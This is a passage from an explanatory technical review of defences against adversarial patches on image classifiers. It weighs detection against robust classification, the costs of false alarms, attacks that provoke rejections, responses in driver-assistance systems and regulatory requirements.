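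### When the defender knows where the patch is

If the defender knows that any patch must lie in a particular region $P$, the factor of two disappears, because two successive changes inside $P$ amount to one change inside $P$.

**Claim.** If a detector $g$ is robust on $x$ against one patch, a defender who knows $P$ can recover the correct label from every version of $x$ with a patch in $P$.

**Proof.** Given the attacked image $\hat x$, search all images that match it outside $P$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return its label. The search must succeed, because the clean image $x$ is among them and $g$ accepts $x$. Any image it finds differs from $x$ only inside $P$, so $g$ must give that image either $y$ or an alarm. It accepted the image, so the label is $y$. ∎

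The converse also holds. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label $y$ whenever it is told where the patch is. A defender who doesn't know the location can run it once for each possible location and raise an alarm if the answers differ. One of the runs uses the true location and returns $y$, so if all the runs agree, their answer is $y$. Basic masking does the same thing, except that it covers each location instead of telling the classifier about it.

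Error-correcting codes follow the same pattern. Let $D$ be the fewest patches that can turn any clean image into a clean image with a different label. With unlimited computing time and a complete list of clean images, a defender can achieve the following:

| $D$ | Patches a detector can catch | Patches a classifier can overcome at known locations | Patches a classifier can overcome at unknown locations |
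|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The case in the top row can occur with real signs. German speed limit signs for 30 and 80 differ only in the first digit. A patch over that digit can turn a picture of one into a perfect picture of the other, and neither a detector nor a classifier can then tell which limit the original sign showed.

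The two middle columns are identical, so in this model detection's whole advantage comes from uncertainty about the patch's location. A detector with a guarantee must still be able to distinguish the signs from what the patch leaves visible, which is a little surprising, because not having to identify the sign under the stickers seems like the main reason detection is easier. But the detector doesn't have to decide which part of the image to ignore. Xiang and colleagues describe the same obstacle in designing PatchCleanser, where one masked copy is free of the patch but it is hard to tell which one.

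The gap between basic masking and PatchCleanser roughly shows how much knowing the patch's location would help. A defender who always knew the location could cover the patch and classify the rest of the image, recovering the label on at least every image that basic masking certifies for detection. Compared with PatchCleanser, that would add about eight percentage points for a 2% patch and about 26 for a patch 112 pixels wide.

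Defences such as SAC and NAPGuard, which find a patch and then erase it, try to gain this advantage by estimating the patch's location. But they estimate it from the attacked image, and an attacker can optimise the patch to make the estimate wrong.

### What the patch count leaves out

The derivation assumes that the attacker can put any pixels inside the patch. The proofs need this assumption because restoring the original pixels has to count as a patch too, and a printed sticker usually can't do that. If a detector only has to catch printable patches, the search in the proof might find an image that can't be printed, and the detector's guarantee would not cover it. The equivalence therefore remains unproved for printed patches, and detecting them could be easier than the table suggests. A detector could exploit the limits of printing, although LGS relied on sharp contrasts in a similar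 way and failed when the attacker took this into account.

For adversarial clothes, the set $\mathcal{R}$ must include a region large enough for the whole pattern, and that region may cover most of the person. If changing that region is enough to turn one clean image into another with a different correct answer, $D$ is 1 and the table gives no guarantee. A detector may still notice real adversarial clothes, because fabric can't display arbitrary pixels.

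Measuring distance by the number of squares needed to cover the changed pixels doesn't work when the lighting changes. If a sticker alters the camera's exposure, almost every pixel changes. Covering a 224 × 224 pixel image takes 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, so even a small change in exposure has a distance of 49.

With a moving camera, one printed patch appears at a different place and size in each frame. Counting each appearance as a separate patch means assuming that the attacker can change its content between frames, which isn't possible with a print. The resulting guarantee would be valid but pessimistic, and it would ignore how an object moves, which is the evidence PercepGuard uses.

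### Letting the defender see the test inputs first

Tramèr's theorem also assumes that the defender fixes the detector before the attacker chooses an input. In transductive learning, the defender first collects the inputs to label, some of which an attacker may have altered, and uses them to choose the model. Tramèr's search then doesn't work directly, because trying a different input could also change the model.

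In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues combined transduction with the option to reject inputs. Palumbo and colleagues say this gives a guarantee that neither can provide alone. The defender makes few errors on the inputs it labels and rejects few natural inputs, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and can replace test inputs with anything. The guarantee applies to classes of models with a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination.

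An example by Gluch and Goldwasser shows that rejection can withstand an unlimited attacker when the models are very simple, even without transduction. The inputs are whole numbers, and the correct label is 1 from some unknown threshold upwards and 0 below it. Suppose the largest training example with label 0 is 412 and the smallest with label 1 is 430. Every threshold that fits the data gives the same labels up to 412 and from 430 onwards, so the detector answers in those ranges and raises an alarm in between. An attacker can submit any number but can never get a wrong answer without an alarm. With enough training data the gap is narrow, so few natural inputs fall into it.

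Image classifiers are far more flexible, so many different networks fit the same training photographs. Because some of those networks will disagree about almost any new picture, this detector would probably reject nearly everything. Palumbo and colleagues report that the method by Goldwasser and colleagues performed poorly with deep networks against GMSA, an attack designed for defences that learn from test inputs.

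Palumbo and colleagues returned to small changes across the whole image, up to a distance $\varepsilon$. Their theoretical defence looks for a classifier $h$ that doesn't change its answer within $\varepsilon/3$ of certain points, and rejects an input if $h$ changes its answer within $\varepsilon/3$ of it. To see why thirds help, draw a straight line from the clean image $x$ to the attacked image $z$, and mark the points $q_1$ and $q_2$ one third and two thirds of the way along. Three steps connect the label of $z$ to the correct one:

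1. If the defence accepts $z$, then $h(z)=h(q_2)$, because $q_2$ is within $\varepsilon/3$ of $z$.
2. The defender chose $h$ to be stable around $q_1$, so $h(q_2)=h(q_1)$.
3. If $h$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon/3$, then $h(q_1)=y$.

The theorem bounds how often the third step fails on new images. It assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors under attacks of up to $2\varepsilon/3$. An earlier result for transduction without rejection assumed the same for attacks of up to $2\varepsilon$. With the same data, adding rejection therefore lets the defender tolerate attacks three times as large. The number of training examples required grows in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the best bound for rejection alone grows exponentially.

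This guarantee is hard to use for two reasons. First, the defender doesn't know $x$, so it can't locate $q_1$ and has to look for a classifier that is stable everywhere within $2\varepsilon/3$ of $z$. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may not exist. Second, the VC dimension of a modern network is usually far larger than the number of training images, so the bound on the error exceeds 100%.

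They therefore built a practical version and tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to $8/255$. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection under strong attacks, including one designed to break the defence, while the best classifier they compared it with had 66.6%. The top classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison now exceeds both, with 75.3%, without rejecting anything or seeing the test inputs in advance. This comparison is not quite fair to transduction, because transduction might improve the newer classifier as well.

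The construction also does not carry over to a single patch, because no image is one third of a patch away from another. If distance is counted in patches, the construction would need at least three patches and a classifier that makes no errors against two. A driving system would also have to adapt its model to new frames while the car is moving. Transduction is more plausible for a service that checks large batches of stored photographs.

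### Answering after the attack arrives

Instead of learning from a batch, a defender could keep some information private and use it only once an input arrives. Gluch and Goldwasser studied this in April 2025 by comparing what they call defence by detection with defence by mitigation. In both, the defender publishes a model $f$ and the attacker responds with an input. In defence by detection, the defender must then either keep $f$'s answer or flag the input. In defence by mitigation, the defender may use its private information to compute a new answer.

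Their definition of mitigation still lets the defender flag an input, so their proof that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification doesn't show that a defender can do without flagging. Tramèr's theorem does show this, at half the distance. Their result is more general than Tramèr's in other respects. It sets no limit on how far an attacked input may be from a natural one, and the conversions are fast.

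A defender can turn a detector into a mitigation method by returning $f$'s answer as the "new" answer and keeping the flag. To turn a mitigation method into a detector, the defender runs it and compares its answer with $f$'s, then flags the input if the answers differ or if the mitigation method raises a flag. Jedi-detect follows the same idea when it classifies an image before and after painting over a suspicious area. The proof allows the resulting detector an error rate up to seven times the original tolerance.

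This comparison only makes sense if each input has one correct answer. If a task has many valid answers, as when a model describes a scene, two good answers will usually differ, so the detector would flag almost every input.

#### A task where detection fails

Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task where mitigation works but detection is impossible, given standard kinds of cryptographic tools. Every input has a difficulty level $k$, and a valid answer is another input of level at least $k+\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$. To produce an input of level $k$, someone needs to know $k$ different digital signatures, which they can only get from training samples. A short cryptographic proof confirms the level without revealing the signatures.

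Suppose the defender trains $f$ on 10,000 samples. The attacker takes an easy input, gives it to $f$, and feeds the answer back in. The levels rise with each step, and after about 200 steps they pass 10,000, where $f$ starts to fail. The attacker then encrypts the hard input and submits it. Since half of all natural inputs are also encrypted, and encryption hides the level, a detector cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary input.

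A defender who uses mitigation keeps some extra samples private. The attacker can only produce inputs slightly harder than those $f$ has mastered, so on the order of $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ extra samples are enough to answer the hard input. In this task, detection is harder than answering correctly, the reverse of what people usually assume about images.

#### What the 2026 version keeps

In October 2026, Gluch and Goldwasser, now with Struss, revised the paper and retitled it *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* The new version replaces detection and mitigation with "adversarial defence", which fixes its answers in advance, and "active adversarial defence", which may compute them after seeing the input. The new terms seem to succeed the old ones, but the definitions have changed.

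The paper keeps the signature-based task, with adjusted constants, and adds a second task in which computing time is the scarce resource. Each input contains the state of a long calculation that has no known shortcut, and a valid answer continues it for roughly $\sqrt{\ell}$ more steps, where $\ell$ is the number already done. Every defence that fixes its model before seeing the input can be beaten, but a defender who waits for the input can continue from the state the attacker supplies. If training took a trillion steps, about a million more are enough.

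The equivalence for classification now appears only as a remark inside a proof. The defender now tosses a private coin during training and, depending on the result, either uses the active defence's flags or flags inputs where the active defence disagrees with $f$. This turns an active defence into a fixed one that needs about as much computing as the active defence's training and answering combined. The separation found for generative tasks therefore cannot occur for classification, and a road-sign classifier gains no such advantage from waiting.

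The first version, from 2025, described its definition of detection as essentially equivalent to the 2020 setting of Goldwasser and colleagues. The new version drops that claim and lists three differences, including that the 2020 defender sees the test inputs before answering and faces an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The new definition of a defence is also much weaker than Tramèr's. For each attacker, the defender must either answer most attacked inputs correctly or flag them at a different rate from natural inputs. The defender doesn't have to flag every harmful input, and the definition doesn't limit false alarms.

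*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proved that every learnable task has at least one of three things: a defence, a hidden watermark that identifies a model, or a transferable attack, which fools every defender with limited computing power while looking natural. The 2026 version's main result for classification removes the watermark from the list. With an error parameter of 1%, its "defence" may get up to 25% of attacked inputs wrong, or it may flag attacked and natural inputs at rates that differ by as little as 0.005 percentage points, which is too small a difference for a practical alarm in a car.

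Transferable attacks exist for some artificial classification tasks. In one, each natural input contains a bit in plain form and the same bit in encrypted form, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model can classify natural inputs by reading the plain bit. The attacker encrypts a random bit and writes another random bit next to it, so the two disagree half the time. Without the key, nobody can find the correct label or notice the mismatch, so both classification and detection fail. Photographs contain no such encryption, and people can usually see an adversarial patch, so this task poorly represents attacks like a sticker on a stop sign.

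## What does an alarm cost, and what should follow it?

Tramèr's definition of a robust detector counts every alarm on an attacked image as a success, whatever happens next. That is reasonable where refusing to classify does little harm. If a face-recognition gate raises an alarm, it stays shut and a guard comes over. *When Not to Classify* (2017) makes a similar point about medical decisions, robots and financial transactions, where a rejection leads to a cautious action instead of an aggressive one. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, and it has to do something even if it has no label for the sign ahead.

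*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label and a loss of $c$ to a rejection, so rejecting reduces the expected loss only if the label's chance of being wrong is greater than $c$. If $c=0$, the best policy is to reject everything. With two possible labels, $c$ must also be below 1/2 for rejection to be useful, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

### Why most alarms are false

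A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame raises 108 false alarms an hour. Several published detectors have rates near 5%, and HiCert at one setting flags almost half of the clean images it classifies correctly. To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, a detector would need a rate of about one in 108 million frames.

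The rarity of attacks makes this worse. Let $b$ be the share of images that carry an attack, $d$ the share of attacks the detector catches, and $q$ its false alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+q\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose one image in a million carries an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of clean images. A million images then produce about 10,000 false alarms and an average of 0.95 correct ones, so about one alarm in 10,500 is correct. Catching every attack would only improve this to about one in 10,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% instead would improve it to about one in 106.

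By the same ratio, the detector is worth having only if stopping one attack is worth more than avoiding about 10,500 false alarms. If a guard spends a minute on each false alarm, that is 175 hours of work.

The attack rate of one in a million is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the place. At a gate where one visitor in a hundred tries to fool the camera, 49% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

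### Waiting for several frames

A system can wait to act until the detector has flagged several frames in a row. If errors were independent across frames, a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate per frame would wrongly flag three given frames in a row with probability $0.001^3$, or one in a billion. At 30 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm every 9,000 hours.

Errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, because whatever confused the detector is usually still in view a thirtieth of a second later. In a printed-patch test in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a complex background caused a false alarm on a clean photograph. A car waiting at a traffic light may face the same background for a minute.

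Suppose the detector still flags 0.1% of frames, but a false alarm in one frame has a 90% chance of continuing into the next. The 108 flagged frames an hour then form about 11 episodes, averaging ten frames each. Of these episodes, $0.9^2=81\%$ last at least three frames, so the three-frame rule only reduces false alarms from about 11 an hour to 9. Waiting longer would remove more of them, but 30 frames take a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 metres.

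### Alarms that someone provokes

An attacker may want to trigger the alarm. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) considers a thief who wants to bring a vehicle to a careful halt to steal it or its cargo. One of the patch attacks in *ControlLoc* (2024) aims to cause a needless emergency stop by making an object appear in the car's path. Neither targets an attack detector, but if a car stops in response to alarms, triggering one would achieve the same thing.

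Certified detection does not stop attackers from provoking alarms. On a certified image, any patch that changes the label must raise an alarm, so an attacker can provoke alarms with a patch made to cause a misreading. Provoking an alarm can be easier than causing a misreading, because a masking detector raises an alarm if even one masked version of the image gets a different label. CrossCert can rule out provoked alarms for some images, and a classifier that always returns a label never raises an alarm.

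Protesters have already stopped driverless cars without using machine learning. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes dozens of incidents in San Francisco in 2023 in which a protest group put a traffic cone on a car's hood, and the car stood still until someone removed the cone. According to Mission Local (2023), the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. An overcautious response to a patch alarm would give such groups another way to stop cars, though a cone is simpler.

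The laboratory evidence mostly concerns defences against small changes to the whole image. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that use a prediction only if they can certify it and otherwise turn to a fallback, such as a person. If the system abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, the average cost is

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

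By one estimate, a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input. Abstaining on 0.1% of inputs and passing them to a person therefore doubles the average time per input, and abstaining on 10% makes it about 100 times as long.

The attacker plants a backdoor during training, so that a small white square in the corner of an image makes certification fail. In one test on handwritten digits, where the attacker controlled the training, the network could certify 97.1% of ordinary images but only 14.6% of those with the square. A weaker attacker, who could only add 1% mislabelled images to the training data, also caused large drops in certification. The network behaved almost normally on clean images, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal the backdoor.

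An attacker may be able to trigger rejections without access to the training. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, examined CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to be unsure about attacked images and then rejects images when it is unsure. It rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and scored 75.5% for robustness with detection under changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of 0.02 or less were enough to make it reject 99.3% of the digits. The usual score doesn't show this weakness because it counts those rejections as successes.

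### Charging for needless rejections

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues therefore charge the defender for rejecting an image that the attacker has barely changed. They call this stratified rejection. Let $r$ be the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ the attacker's limit. One possible charge is a ramp,

$$\ell(r)=\left(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t$$

With $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $t=2$, rejecting a clean image costs 1, rejecting a change of $2/255$ costs 0.56, and rejecting a change of $6/255$ costs 0.06. Another option is a step, which charges 1 up to some small size and nothing beyond it. The attacker chooses whichever change hurts most, so the total robust loss is

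$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{x'}\ \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\},\ \ \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,x'))\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ ranges over all images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term charges 1 for a wrong label without an alarm, and the second charges for the rejection.

Consistent Prediction-based Rejection (CPR) is a defence that starts with an adversarially trained classifier. For each input, CPR takes ten small steps in the direction that most reduces confidence in the predicted label, staying within a short distance of the input. If the label changes, CPR rejects the input. This is a fast approximation of Tramèr's method for turning a classifier into a detector. Tramèr's method checks every nearby input.

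An idealised case shows why a short search distance helps. Suppose every clean image is at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon$ from the boundary where its label would change, and the defence rejects any image within $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ of a boundary. An image changed by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon$ stays outside the rejection zone and still gets the right label. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker has to cross the boundary and go more than $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ beyond it, which takes a change of more than $\varepsilon$.

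The table gives the total robust loss (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to $8/255$. The researchers set each method to reject about 5% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

| Method | Only rejecting clean images costs anything | Rejecting changes up to 0.4/255 also costs 1 | Ramp with $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Adversarial training, rejecting low confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
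| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

CCAT goes from poor to useless when rejecting tiny changes counts as an error. CPR's loss barely changes, so needless rejections are not its main problem. Its remaining loss of 0.43 comes almost entirely from wrong labels and from errors or rejections on clean images. The researchers tested CPR with several attacks designed for it, some to provoke rejections and others to get wrong labels past the check. This is a better test than most detectors receive. CPR did worse than simple confidence-based rejection in one comparison, on handwritten digits with the ramp (0.133 against 0.097), because it tends to reject large changes that the classifier could have handled.

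None of these tests used patches. A version for patches would need a different measure of how much the attacker has changed, perhaps the share of the sign that the patch covers. An alarm over a small sticker on the edge of a readable stop sign would then carry a larger penalty than one over a patch that hides half the word.

### What abstaining must give up

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that a defender cannot improve robustness for free by rejecting more. They define the nominal error as the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or rejects, and the adversarial error as the share of attacked inputs that it gets wrong without rejecting. Take a classifier with two labels, keep its decision boundary fixed, and enlarge the region where it abstains. The nominal error rises by

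$$p_0\int_{\Delta_0} f_0\,dx+p_1\int_{\Delta_1} f_1\,dx$$

$\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ are the newly rejected areas where the classifier used to answer 0 and 1. $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of clean inputs with those labels, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the frequencies of those labels. The integrals add up the clean inputs that used to get the right answer and now get none. The adversarial error falls by the share of attacked inputs in those areas that used to get a wrong answer.

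The result follows almost directly from the definitions and holds only for a fixed classifier. A better classifier can reduce both errors, as happened when certified detectors switched to models that tolerate masked areas. But a defender who can only adjust the threshold must accept more of one error to reduce the other. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) builds this tradeoff into training, with an objective that explicitly balances robustness against accuracy.

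### Matching the response to the detector

Human review requires a detector with few false alarms, and preferably one that shows the reviewer where to look. A person who spends ten seconds on each alarm can handle 360 an hour, which is enough for three cameras that each produce 108 false alarms an hour. The number of requests for review can also jump without any attack. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco when its driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation before crossing, and a spike in these requests caused a backlog that added to the congestion. Waymo then gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

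A driver who has to take over needs the alarm early. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated attacks on OpenPilot, which drivers use in real cars. They fed in errors instead of using actual patches. Earlier studies had found that patches cause these errors, which affect the distance to the car ahead, the steering, or both. Without any intervention, every simulated drive ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each response prevented.

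| Response | Wrong distance | Wrong steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Emergency braking with the attacked data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |

At the simulated speed of 50 miles per hour, a car travels 56 metres in 2.5 seconds. When the driver reacted to steering attacks after one second instead of 2.5, the share of prevented accidents rose from 48.33% to 77.5%. An alarm that sounds 1.5 seconds earlier might have a similar effect, although the simulated drivers responded to warnings and visible danger, not to a patch detector.

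Responses can also interfere with one another. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but the driver, emergency braking and a check on unsafe commands together prevented only about half. The command check is more likely to have caused this drop than the emergency braking, which Chen, Xiao and colleagues blame because it overrides the driver. Without emergency braking, the driver and the command check prevented just 38.33% of accidents, and adding the braking raised that figure.

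The first two rows of the table are also the best argument for a second sensor. Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it had its own data, but prevented fewer than a fifth of them when it shared the attacked data. A system that responds to an alarm by consulting another sensor can tolerate many false alarms, because an unnecessary check does little harm. But the detector has to indicate what is in doubt, because only the camera can read a sign.

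Stopping the car requires the most from a detector. False alarms must be extremely rare and hard to trigger deliberately, and the alarm must come while there is still room to stop. The car also has to find a safe place to stop, relying on the same cameras whose input the detector has just flagged. Slowing down is a milder option that gives the system time to capture the sign from closer up.

A system that erases the suspected patch and keeps driving can tolerate false alarms, but its detector has to locate the patch well enough that the car does not act on a wrong label. A system could also combine responses. It could check a second sensor or erase the suspected patch after every alarm, and stop the car only when the alarm persists and another sensor supports it.

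### Do most systems need any of this?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models yet. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A-z$, and a share $p$ of inputs are attacks. Every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none against the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even at

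$$z=A\,p$$

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. If attacks make up one input in a million, it can lose almost nothing. At that rate, losing a full point would be justified only if an error caused by an attack did about 10,600 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Training a robust model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a standard one.

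Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper protections outside the model, such as requiring users to register, adding simple rules, and checking random samples of predictions by hand. One of their examples is a printed sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition. They note that a human operator could crop out the sticker, and wearing something so conspicuous may attract the attention the wearer wanted to avoid. In another example, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million. There, they would have required fingerprints or in-person registration, which would also help against a patch.

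These protections depend on controlling who can submit an input, which isn't possible for a car because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. Raff and colleagues also consider attacks with full knowledge of the model impractical in most businesses, except where customers can take the product apart, as they can with a car. Their formula counts only the company's costs, while much of the harm from a misread stop sign falls on other people. They do recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build on.

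Their argument is convincing for an ordinary business but weaker for cars. Even for cars, published attacks on commercial vehicles have a low success rate and no attacks in use have been documented, which suggests that $p$ is very small. A very small $p$ favours measures that also protect against ordinary failures, such as an independent sensor for emergency braking, over an alarm that is useful only against patches.

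### What rules and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate them. It lists measures to detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a mistake, to be used "where appropriate". Backup and fail-safe plans also count as ways to make a system robust. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, so a company could choose a robust classifier, a detector with a fallback, or both.

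The European Parliament announced in June that members had approved changes to simplify the AI Act while keeping its main provisions (*AI Act*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the new regulation postpones the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to a list of uses that includes identifying people by their faces at a distance. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to separate rules on vehicle approval, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

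The US NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides common terms for attacks and defences. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance, so it does not require anyone to detect adversarial patches.
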